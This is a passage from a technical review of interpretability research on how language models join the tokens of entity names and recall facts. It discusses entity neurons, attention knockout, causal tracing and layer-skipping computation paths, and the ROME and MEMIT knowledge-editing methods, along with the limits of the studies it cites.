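The evidence for real names is thinner. *Patchscopes* (2024) has Vicuna 13B describe in words what a hidden state represents. Given the vector at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. It described a royal title from layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only from layer 6. The vector seems to incorporate the name from right to left, but this is a single example.

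*What's in a Name?* (2026) reports patching effects for drug names in Meditron3, a medical model. Within the name, the last token had the largest effect (0.176, at layer 4), compared with 0.023 for middle tokens and 0.004 for the first. This fits the idea that the model combines the tokens of a name at the last one. However, the ending of a drug name often reveals the drug's class, so the last token might matter most for that reason alone.

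### Neurons that give access to an entity

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single MLP neurons that respond to one entity and give the model access to stored facts about that entity. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

To find the cell for Donald Trump, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. The stability score of a neuron is

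S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to the name and about equally in every prompt. The researchers took the highest-scoring neuron as the candidate cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, this neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 198 of 200 popular entities. They note that they used only two prompts per entity, which can make the choice unstable.

Yona and colleagues tested the candidate cells by multiplying each neuron's activation by factors that went down to −3. When they suppressed Barack Obama's cell, a normalized score for recall of facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at nearly 1.0. For 131 of the 200 cells, this kind of suppression impaired recall about the target entity without disrupting the model generally. They describe this as evidence that the cells are necessary. But a factor of −3 makes a neuron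 write the opposite of its usual output at three times the strength, rather than just switching it off. The test therefore shows that the cell strongly influences recall, but not how much the model could recall if the cell were merely silent.

In the second test, injection, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", set the hidden state at "X" to an average over many entities, and then activated one entity's cell. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, it succeeded 63.3 percent of the time with the correct cell, and 1.8 percent of the time with either the average alone or another entity's cell.

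A single neuron worked almost as well as several. Of 79 entities, 41 passed with one neuron and 42 with several. These success rates are probably somewhat inflated, because Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best result. The average state also represents an entity of some kind already, so the neuron only has to determine which one.

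The same neuron often responds to different forms of a name. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did the forms of "Paris" in several scripts. This suggests that such a neuron represents an identity rather than one sequence of tokens.

The published list of cells gives some reason for doubt. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, so some cells may respond mainly to that word. Many of the other entities have one-word names, such as Paris and London, which the tokenizer may not split. Success with these names is weak evidence of how a model joins tokens.

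Gopal and colleagues provide a further check, because they studied the instruction-tuned version of the same model, in which 190 of the 200 entities keep the same top cell. When they replaced Devanagari hidden states with Latin ones, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, well after the entity cells. If an early neuron had already given both spellings the same identity, the replacement should have changed little. But their names were often less familiar than "Paris", and the state they replaced also reflects a comparison with another name.

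Strong causal evidence for entity cells comes only from Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and only for popular entities. In each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 cells passed the suppression test, but only 5 of those also passed the injection test. In OLMo-7B, 23 of 37 did, but suppressing one entity's cell also impaired recall about another entity.

### Words, identities and the place for an edit

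Busigin and Pinter describe a smooth process with no threshold, while Yona and colleagues describe a compact mechanism, a single neuron that opens access to an entity. A process could be both smooth and compact if a single neuron carried the signal and the result changed gradually as that neuron became more active. Ranking the neurons of Llama's layer 1 MLP by their contribution to canonicity would show how many neurons are involved in joining words.

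Another possibility is that the model first joins words gradually and then uses compact neurons to identify entities. The timing in Llama-2-7b is consistent with this, since the model joins split words by layers 2 to 6, and *On Entity Identification in Language Models* found that mentions of the same entity cluster best at layers 6 to 8. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the entity cells lie at about the depth where models with rotary encoding are still joining tokens, so the two steps would have to overlap. The evidence for the two steps also comes mainly from different models. Frequency may matter more than the distinction between words and identities; famous entities may get their own neurons, while rarer ones rely on many components. Frequency also mattered more than token count when Morand and colleagues had models rebuild names from a single vector.

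The two accounts suggest different places for an edit. If joining is gradual, an edit should come after the tokens have been joined. Layer 1 would be a poor target, since its MLP helps to build thousands of unrelated words. For a four-token name, the split-word results suggest waiting until about layer 5 in Llama-2-7b and layer 17 in GPT-2 XL. An edit can also come too late. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that replacing the state at the entity's token changed the answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases in early and middle layers, but in only 2 to 4 percent in late layers. Even in the right layer, an edit tied to a name's usual vector may fail when the name is split into tokens in an unusual way that produces a different vector.

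If an entity cell exists, an editor could change that neuron's output, and the change should apply to every spelling that activates it. But the cell gives access to many facts, so this would suit forgetting a person better than correcting the name of a spouse. It would also affect any other entity that shares the cell, as Madrid does with its football club. Yona and colleagues tried to change a single fact, Obama's spouse, by optimizing a vector to add at the layer of his cell. They rewarded a new answer about his wife and penalized changes to six other facts, such as his birthplace. This was one case study, and it changed the model's activations rather than its weights.

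An entity cell seems to provide access to facts rather than store them, which is the main difficulty for unlearning. Disabling the cell could leave the facts intact in later layers, where the model might still reach them by another route.

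## Intervening in the recall of facts about an entity

After a model joins the pieces of a name, it still has to recall the fact needed to answer the prompt. Researchers study this recall by blocking parts of the computation and measuring how much worse the model's answers get. These experiments show which components supply facts about an entity, and whether the model can still recall a fact when some of those components are blocked.

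### Blocking attention and layers

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly. Their main technique, attention knockout, masks attention to chosen earlier positions. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, it can stop the final position, "by", from attending to "Beats Music". Because information could still get through in a neighboring layer, they blocked attention in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

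Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject.

*Relation Before Entity* measured this delay by patching the state at the final position. When the model is asked for the capital of France, patching in a state from a question about France's language should change the answer to "French" if that state carries the relation, and patching in one from a question about Japan's capital should change it to "Tokyo" if that state carries the entity. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the relation began to control the answer at layer 10 and the entity at layer 20. The gap was between 10 and 16 layers in all four models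 tested.

The late transfer from the subject also appears in Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) adapted the technique to these models and tested it on 672 facts that all the compared models knew. Cutting the final position off from the subject did the most damage in the later middle layers, as it did in GPT-2. But GPT-2 depended on the relation tokens mainly in very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them mainly in late ones.

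Many layers can therefore add facts to the subject's vector before the final position uses it. To measure what they add, Geva and colleagues treated the vector at the last subject token as if it came from the top layer, converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these tokens that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

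The attributes rate at the last subject token rises through the layers to nearly 50 percent, far above the rate at other positions. Averaging the input embeddings of a name's tokens gives only 4.1 percent in GPT-2. Using the best single token of each name gives 19.3 percent on average, so some information about an entity is already attached to a single token of its name. Converting to vocabulary scores is approximate, especially in early layers, and this may exaggerate the rise.

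To find where the added facts come from, the researchers zeroed the output of either attention or the MLPs at the last subject token, for ten consecutive layers. Zeroing the early MLPs cut the attributes rate by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30 percent.

This result does not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a study of 17 models, includes a similar test that zeroes five layers at a time. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT models and Llama-3.1-8B. In most Qwen models and in Llama-3.2-3B, removing early attention also caused a large drop. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers and editors should target those layers.

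But early attention also carries information from the earlier tokens of a name to its last token. Removing it could leave the model unable to tell which entity the prompt mentions, even if every fact is stored in the MLPs. Another test by Choe and colleagues gives some support to this reading. They corrupted the subject with noise, restored a clean internal state, and then cut off one component at a time. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, cutting off the most influential MLP layer removed 84 percent of the benefit of restoring the state, compared with only 8 percent for the most influential attention layer. They explain the small attention effect differently, suggesting that information can take other routes around a blocked attention layer.

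### Copying out the requested fact

An enriched vector contains many facts, and the model has to select one. Geva and colleagues took what attention adds to the final position in each layer and converted it into vocabulary scores. If the top token matched the model's eventual answer, they counted an extraction event. Attention produced at least one such event for 68.2 percent of prompts in GPT-2, and the MLPs did so for 31.3 percent. When they blocked attention to the subject, the rate for attention fell to 30.2 percent.

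Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector promoted. Attention must therefore select the answer rather than copy the subject's most prominent attribute.

A patching experiment provides the clearest evidence that extraction depends on enrichment. The researchers took the subject's states from an early layer and supplied them to attention in all later layers, as if enrichment had stopped there. The extraction rate fell by up to 50 percent. Doing the same to the other tokens had a weaker effect, apparently because their states are ready much earlier.

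Some facts also seem to be stored in the attention weights. In 30.2 percent of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head linked one of the name's tokens to the answer. GPT-2 has about 150 heads with such links, mostly in its upper layers. The calculation behind these figures uses the tokens' input embeddings instead of the enriched vectors that the heads receive, so it only approximates what they do. If it is roughly right, an edit that changes only an MLP leaves some links between the name and the old answer in place.

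### From an athlete's name to a sport

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind traced one kind of fact in more detail. They asked Pythia 2.8B which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays: baseball, basketball or American football. They included only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. A surname alone usually doesn't reveal the sport, so the model has to combine the tokens of the name.

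The team simplified the network step by step and checked its accuracy after each change. They ended up with a circuit of three parts:

1. Layers 0 and 1 bring the tokens of the name together at the last one.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 convert the combined tokens into a representation of the athlete that includes the sport.
3. Attention heads, chiefly one in layer 16, carry the sport from the last name token to the final position.

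For two-token names, the first part is close to simple addition. The model adds a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname, and keeps the two in separate subspaces so that "Duncan" as a first name differs from "Duncan" as a surname. A linear classifier can't easily read the person's sport from this sum, but by layer 6 it can identify the sport with about 90 percent accuracy.

The team then tested how much of the network is needed for recall. When they replaced the later layers with a simple classifier built from the weights of the head in layer 16, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. They then gave the model the name without the rest of the prompt and removed the contribution of attention from layer 2 onward. This simplified circuit reached 94 percent if it included enough MLP layers, and 85 percent if it stopped at layer 6. Guessing among the three sports would give about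 33 percent.

In this case, joining the tokens and looking up the fact are nearly separate steps. Attention finishes most of the joining by layer 2, about as early as Llama-2-7b joins two-piece words in Busigin and Pinter's experiments. The lookup takes several more layers, and accuracy rises fairly smoothly with each added layer, so the choice of layer 6 as the end point is partly arbitrary. The circuit covers only one relation with three possible answers, and other facts may require more of the network.

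### Several contributions to one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the extraction step in the same model. The residual stream is converted into vocabulary scores almost linearly, so researchers can calculate how much each component directly adds to each possible answer's score. Chughtai and colleagues also divided each attention head's contribution according to the tokens it came from.

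They found three kinds of attention head. A subject head gets at least ten times as much of its effect on the correct answer from the subject tokens as from the relation tokens. For a relation head the ratio is reversed, and mixed heads lie in between. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads raise the scores of Italy and Rome, while relation heads raise those of many countries, including Italy and Spain. MLPs at the final position also raise the scores of many countries. Italy gets the highest total score because both the subject and the relation add to it, even though a single component might not have scored it above every alternative.

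Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when those facts are irrelevant to the prompt. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Similarly, relation heads do not depend on the subject. When the researchers replaced the output of the main relation heads with output from other prompts, performance did not fall on average.

This account complicates the idea that the final position retrieves a single fact, but it does not show that the model has backup routes, because components too weak to produce an answer alone cannot replace one another. It also does not predict that an old answer will return after an edit. If an edit changes the subject's vector, subject heads will read the changed vector, and relation heads will still promote Spain about as much as Italy.

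Mixed heads are a more plausible source of trouble. They often favor the correct answer even when reading from the relation tokens, because information about the subject has already spread there. An edit applied after this happens would not change the information that has already spread from the name. But Chughtai and colleagues did not study this spread rigorously, and their evidence comes mostly from a small, handwritten set of facts. They also counted a fact as known if the answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens.

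Fact recall appears to run in only one direction. Training a model on "A is B" strengthens the components that recognize A and produce B, but those components don't help it recognize B and produce A. This could partly explain why models trained on "A is B" often fail on "B is A". Similarly, editing the facts stored under "Space Needle" might not change the model's answers to questions about Seattle.

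The vector for an entity may also be less reusable than the three-stage account implies. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* with pairs of questions, such as who developed the software SLIB and which programming language it uses. They recorded how the hidden states change when "JDeveloper" replaces "SLIB" in one question. They then added this change to the hidden states for the other question, halfway up the network, and compared the effect with replacing the name in that question.

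In a small Qwen model, the transferred change came 45 percent closer to the true effect than a prediction of no change, and in a small Llama model it came 49 percent closer. Most of what transferred was a shift common to both questions, for example toward Oracle, JDeveloper's developer. The transfer did not reliably reproduce the part specific to each question, which should push the developer question toward "Oracle Corporation" and the language question toward "Java". Results varied with model size and prompt format, and the transfer worked better in some larger models. Even so, a change to an entity's state that works for one question may not work fully for another.

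### Finding the layers that a fact requires

The experiments so far remove blocks of layers or individual components. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) instead looked for a small set of layers that is enough to recall a given fact. They call such a set a computation path, and consider it minimal if removing any layer from it would lose the answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token.

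The main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". An operation called lock copies the state of "Angela Merkel" after a certain layer into every higher layer, so the name receives no further processing while the rest of the prompt does. If the model still answers "German", the processing of the name up to that layer was enough to produce the answer. The earliest layer for which this holds is layer 9.

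A second operation, isolate, tests whether the model can skip some of the layers below that point. It uses a matching prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Each layer on a proposed path receives Merkel's state from the previous layer on the path. The skipped layers receive Gates's states, so any information that reaches other tokens from those layers supports "English". If the answer is still "German", the model did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

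The search is greedy, skipping as many layers as it can at each step. It first tries to send Merkel's input embeddings directly to a high layer. A jump to layer 5 fails because the model outputs "English". A jump to layer 4 succeeds, so layer 4 becomes the first layer on the path. From there, the longest successful jump leads to layer 8. The search continues until locking the latest state gives the right answer or the path reaches the layer found by the first lock test.

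On average, Llama needed no further processing of the name after layer 4.61, and Qwen needed none after layer 7.97, though some facts required processing until layer 15 or even 20. Most paths had more than two steps, counting the embedding as the first. Hochman and colleagues conclude that no single layer retrieves a given fact. This agrees with the athlete study, in which the lookup extended over several MLPs. It is also compatible with the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found, if activating one neuron starts a computation that later layers complete.

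The title's claim that retrieval is non-contiguous fits Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6 percent of the paths skipped at least one layer. Only 33.1 percent did in Llama, so the path for most facts was an unbroken run of early layers. Broad facts, such as the continent a place is in, sometimes required fewer layers than specific ones, such as the location of a company's headquarters, but the ranking of facts by number of layers differed between the two models.

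Locking leaves the lower layers unchanged, so other tokens can still draw on Merkel's states there. An average of 4.61 therefore does not mean that the vector at about that layer contains everything the model needs. When the researchers kept only the final state of the path and replaced all the earlier ones with Gates's, Llama lost the correct answer in 44.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 56.1 percent.

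Hochman and colleagues also checked at which layers information has to leave the name partway along the path. In about half of the paths in Llama and 64 percent in Qwen, other tokens needed to receive correct information from at least one layer. Roughly 15 percent of all paths required this as early as layer 0, before the model could have done much to retrieve the fact. This result, which they had not expected, suggests that the words after a name sometimes pick up raw information about it and help recall the fact. An edit at a later layer of the last subject token could miss their contribution.

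### Alternative paths

Hochman and colleagues looked for other paths to the same fact by rerunning the search without requiring it to finish by the layer where the first lock test had succeeded. They found a different path for 80.1 percent of the prompts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper in the network. The table gives averages for the original (primary) paths and the alternatives.

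| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Steps, including the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Paths in which other tokens need information from the name partway | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |

Processing of the name at layer 14 could still affect the answer. *Relation Before Entity* found that in Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the Llama model used here, the entity did not control the final position until layer 20.

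The researchers also joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one and found at least one working combination for 35.4 percent of prompts in Llama and 32.8 percent in Qwen. A single layer in one path sometimes performed the same function as several layers in the other.

These results are the most direct evidence so far for the third claim of the assembly explanation, that other paths lead to the same knowledge. But the search finds these paths by forcing the model to use them. In an ordinary run, every layer processes the name, and the primary path has usually made the answer available long before the alternative path ends. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether models use the deeper layers this way in normal operation, and suggest that the alternative paths may be left over from training.

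The choice of intervention also affects which paths the search finds. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own most recent state instead of Gates's, the primary paths hardly changed. The alternatives kept about the same number of steps but ended deeper, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The number of steps therefore seems to be more stable than the layers where they occur. A greedy search can also miss valid paths, and they ran it with only two end points, so they regard their figures as a lower bound on the number of alternatives.

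The experiment tests redundancy across layers. It replaces the states at all the tokens of a name together, so it cannot show whether the model could recall a fact from only some of those tokens. Nearly all the names had more than one token, which leaves too few single-token names for a useful comparison. The same redundancy might exist for single-token names, which require no joining.

### Recall without a readable name

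If a model recalled facts by first joining a name's tokens, then identifying the entity and then retrieving facts about it, the entity's identity should be detectable at some layer. Hochman and colleagues looked for it with the method from *Patchscopes*. They took the vector at the last token of each name from every layer and inserted it into a new prompt that listed other names with short descriptions. They counted the entity as resolved if the model then wrote out the full name.

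This happened for only 12.9 percent of the primary paths in Llama and 9.1 percent in Qwen, and for 9.1 and 6.6 percent of the alternative paths. The models had answered all of these prompts correctly. Hochman and colleagues infer that recall does not generally require an identity that this method can detect.

One possible reason is that the test is applied at too early a layer. Primary paths in Llama end at layer 4.61 on average, while *Patchscopes* could recover Princess Diana from her full title only from layer 6 onward, in a different model. The facts might become available before the model can spell the name. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because the alternative paths end much later and yield even fewer names. Skipping so many layers may produce unusual vectors that are harder for the model to decode into text.

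Writing out the full name is also a strict test of whether a model has identified an entity. Some of the wrong names in Morand and colleagues' reconstructions still referred to the right entity, and an entity cell could distinguish one person from another without making the spelling of the name available. The low rates therefore show that models often recall facts without a state from which they can write the full name, but they do not show that models recall facts without identifying the entity.

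A model may not need to identify an entity to answer some questions about it. It could guess that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German because "Merkel" looks like a German surname. Many CounterFact questions concern languages, countries and other properties that a name can suggest. This is less of a problem for the athlete study, because a name gives little indication of which of three American sports a person plays. Repeating the search for computation paths on facts that names don't suggest would show whether a readable identity appears more often when the model cannot guess.

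If the model can recall each fact about Merkel using partly processed pieces of her name, removing a single state that identifies her might leave much of the knowledge accessible.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that their findings could also explain why the layers that seem to hold a fact are often not the best ones to edit. An edit may work because it changes a step that recall requires, whether or not the edited layer stores the fact. The researchers did not edit any weights, so this remains a hypothesis. An edited layer could also lie on both the primary and the alternative path, and then the alternative path would not bypass the edit.

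If backup paths operate in ordinary runs, they should hinder unlearning more than editing. Unlearning has to stop every path from producing the old answer, while an edit can succeed by making the new answer stronger, even if some layers still support the old one.

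## How ROME rewrites one layer, and whether the choice of layer matters

Locate-then-edit methods require choosing a layer and a token position to change. Meng and colleagues chose both for ROME using an experiment called causal tracing, which seemed to show where GPT-2 recalls a fact. Later studies mostly support their choice of position but have found much less connection between the tracing results and the best layer to edit.

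### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. It runs the model three times on the same text, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the researchers record the vector at every position and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model loses track of what the prompt is about and "Seattle" becomes less likely. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one clean vector. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carries information from which the model can produce the answer. Two differences in the probability of the correct answer summarize the result:

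total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the final position also had strong effects, as expected, since the model is about to produce the answer there.

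Meng and colleagues then restored either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the last subject token. The MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored a clean vector while keeping the MLP outputs at that position corrupted. Clean vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect, but those from the lowest layers lost theirs, so an early vector helps only if the middle MLPs can process it.

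"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that the middle MLPs receive a vector that identifies the subject and add stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the final position. The paper also conjectures that any of these middle layers could store any given fact equally well. ROME tests this hypothesis by writing a new fact into one middle MLP. The hypothesis would gain support if the new fact held under rewording and the edit didn't affect similar subjects.

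### The edit, step by step

ROME changes only the second matrix of one MLP. This matrix, W, turns a key into a value. To make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME takes three steps.

The first step finds the key. ROME places short random texts in front of the name, runs the model on each, and records the MLP's intermediate vector at the last subject token. The key k* is the average of these vectors:

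k* = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the name and xⱼ is one of N random prefixes, each 2 to 10 tokens long. Averaging helps because words before a name can change the vector at its last token.

The second step uses gradient descent to find the value, a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when v* replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. A second term in the objective penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. The search doesn't change the model's weights.

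The third step writes the pair into the matrix:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C is the uncentered covariance of keys, estimated from Wikipedia text, and describes the directions in which ordinary keys tend to lie. Ŵ disturbs the layer's existing associations less, measured by squared error, than any other matrix that maps k* exactly to v*. The added term is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which is why the method's name includes "rank-one".

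On CounterFact, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one for practically all edits to GPT-2 XL, and for 96.4 percent of paraphrased prompts. For neighboring subjects, the original object was more probable in 75.4 percent of cases, down from 78.1 percent before editing. The edits also affected free text, and after one changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field of work to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

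ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together and spreads each change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, MEMIT first computes the total change required in the last subject token's vector at layer 8. It then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, so each layer contributes about equally. After editing each layer, MEMIT recalculates the keys and the remaining change, because the edit alters the input to all later layers.

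Within a layer, MEMIT uses

Δ = R Kᵀ (C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where K contains the keys of all the new facts, R contains the changes they still need, and C₀ is a scaled version of the key covariance. ROME forces an exact match for its one new key, whereas this formula balances the errors on new facts against those on old ones. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with real facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE, the model gave the right answer to 96.7 percent of the edited questions. When ROME made the same edits one after another, the figure was 21.0 percent.

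MEMIT partly addresses the assembly explanation's second claim by changing six layers instead of one. But it still takes every key from a single position, the last subject token.

### What a different key receives

The update formula shows what happens when the edited layer receives some other key k. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives

Ŵk = Wk + (v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The bracket (v* − Wk*) is the intended change. The fraction after it is a single number that scales this change for k. If k equals k*, the fraction is 1 and the layer outputs v*.

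In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1. The denominator is then 1, and the numerator is the cosine of the angle between the keys. A key whose cosine with k* is 0.3 receives 30 percent of the intended change, and a key at a right angle to k* receives none.

With a realistic C, the fraction can differ greatly from the cosine. Take k* = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and k = (0.8, 0, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.64. Suppose most keys have a large first component, so that C is diagonal with entries 16, 1 and 1. C⁻¹ then divides the first component's contribution by 16. The numerator is 0.64/16 = 0.04 and the denominator is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, so k receives only 10 percent of the change. This weighting reduces the edit's effect on other landmarks whose keys resemble the Space Needle's only in features that most keys share. It would also reduce the effect on another name for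 the Space Needle if the two names' keys shared only those features.

A different name or token split can therefore fail to trigger the edit. The edited MLP responds to a vector at one token, not to the Space Needle itself, and that vector may still depend on the pieces from which the model built the name. For a single fact, MEMIT's formula reduces to almost the same fraction, with C₀ in place of C and 1 added to the denominator, so the edit at each of its layers depends on the key in the same way.

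The formula does not determine whether 30 percent of the change is enough to produce the new answer. The rest of the network is nonlinear, and much depends on how far ahead the new answer was under the full edit. A poor match between keys is also not always caused by how the model joins tokens. Two names for one country could each be a single token and still produce different keys. Splitting the same name into unusual tokens gives better evidence, because the tokens change while the written name stays the same. Ordinary paraphrase tests provide little evidence about either case, since they usually repeat the name exactly and so produce nearly the same key.

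A flaw in ROME's original code suggests that even a change of prefix can sometimes matter a lot. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) investigated single edits that made a model repeat one word endlessly. They found that the code used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key from the unprefixed prompt in others. The denominator was therefore a weighted similarity between two different keys. If it was close to zero, dividing by it would have produced a very large update, and the damaging edits did have unusually large updates.

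Using the averaged key throughout eliminated the collapses. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, a combined score for edit success, paraphrases and neighboring facts was 80.2, compared with 57.5 for the original code. The flaw in that code may have contributed to ROME's poor result in the comparison with MEMIT, which also involved thousands of successive edits to GPT-J.

A matching key is not always enough either, because every key receives some multiple of the same vector, v* − Wk*, and another form of the question might need a change in a different direction. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) measured this for 82 facts that ROME edited in English in Llama-3.1-8B. It took the change that each fact would need in another language and measured the part at a right angle to the English change. At layer 20, this part was 86 to 90 percent as large as the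 English change for German, Hindi and Urdu. Choosing the best of seven layers for each fact lowered it only to 77 to 80 percent, even though the choice used information from the target language that an editor would not have. A better choice of layer therefore cannot remove most of this mismatch.

### Tracing and the success of edits

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this separately for each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew. They applied ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

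rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. For every fact and layer, they also ran causal tracing, restoring five neighboring MLP layers at a time, and calculated how much of the lost probability this recovered.

At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, stronger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, while tracing effects alone explained 1.6 percent. Adding tracing effects to the choice of layer raised the explained share only to 94.8 percent.

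The choice of layer matters less for ROME than the figure of 94.7 percent suggests. The average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, which follows from the architecture. Attention can carry an MLP's output from the subject to the final position only in a later layer, and the last layer has no layer after it. Scores at the other layers were also so close to the maximum that there was little variation left for tracing to predict.

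For this reason, the researchers' other experiments are more informative. They tried four variants of the task:

- making the model give the answer it had produced with a noisy subject
- erasing the true answer by minimizing its probability
- strengthening the true answer
- making the model give the true answer even when the subject is noisy

The researchers also compared ROME with MEMIT and with two forms of fine-tuning, which is ordinary further training, here restricted to one or five layers. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. This left much more room for tracing to help, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer correctly despite noise, the variant most similar to tracing. Tracing gave no useful guidance for erasing a fact, even though knowing the fact's location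 might seem most valuable for that task.

These results do not directly contradict those of Meng and colleagues, who compared averages over many facts. In GPT-2 XL, their edits generalized best at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the tracing effect was strongest. Tracing may identify a range of layers suitable for editing most facts without identifying the best layer for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where the model's vectors carry information about a fact, which need not be the best place to change the model's output.

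Two studies from 2026 tested edits at many layers and reached similar results. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) applied the corrected version of ROME at each layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma3-12B. It compared the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact. On zsRE and CounterFact, the single layer reached an accuracy of at least 0.967 on the edited prompts and was at most 0.024 below the fact-by-fact choice.

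The gap was larger on a third dataset, WikiBio, but the best fixed layer still beat the layer chosen by tracing. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best fixed layer, and 0.69 with the layer chosen by tracing. If facts were stored in many different layers and success depended mainly on editing the right one, a fixed layer should have done much worse.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that ranked highest in tracing were almost exactly the layers where MEMIT worked best (a rank correlation of 0.98), but in Dream the two patterns diverged. It is therefore risky to rely on tracing without trying the edits.

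### The position of the edit

The evidence for the last subject token is stronger. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at that token. Edits at earlier or later tokens had worse generalization, worse specificity, or both.

*Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy falls when the edit is moved from the subject to the last token of the question. The table shows percentage accuracy on the edited questions and on paraphrases of them.

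| Method and position | Edited question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, subject | 77.9 | 68.4 |
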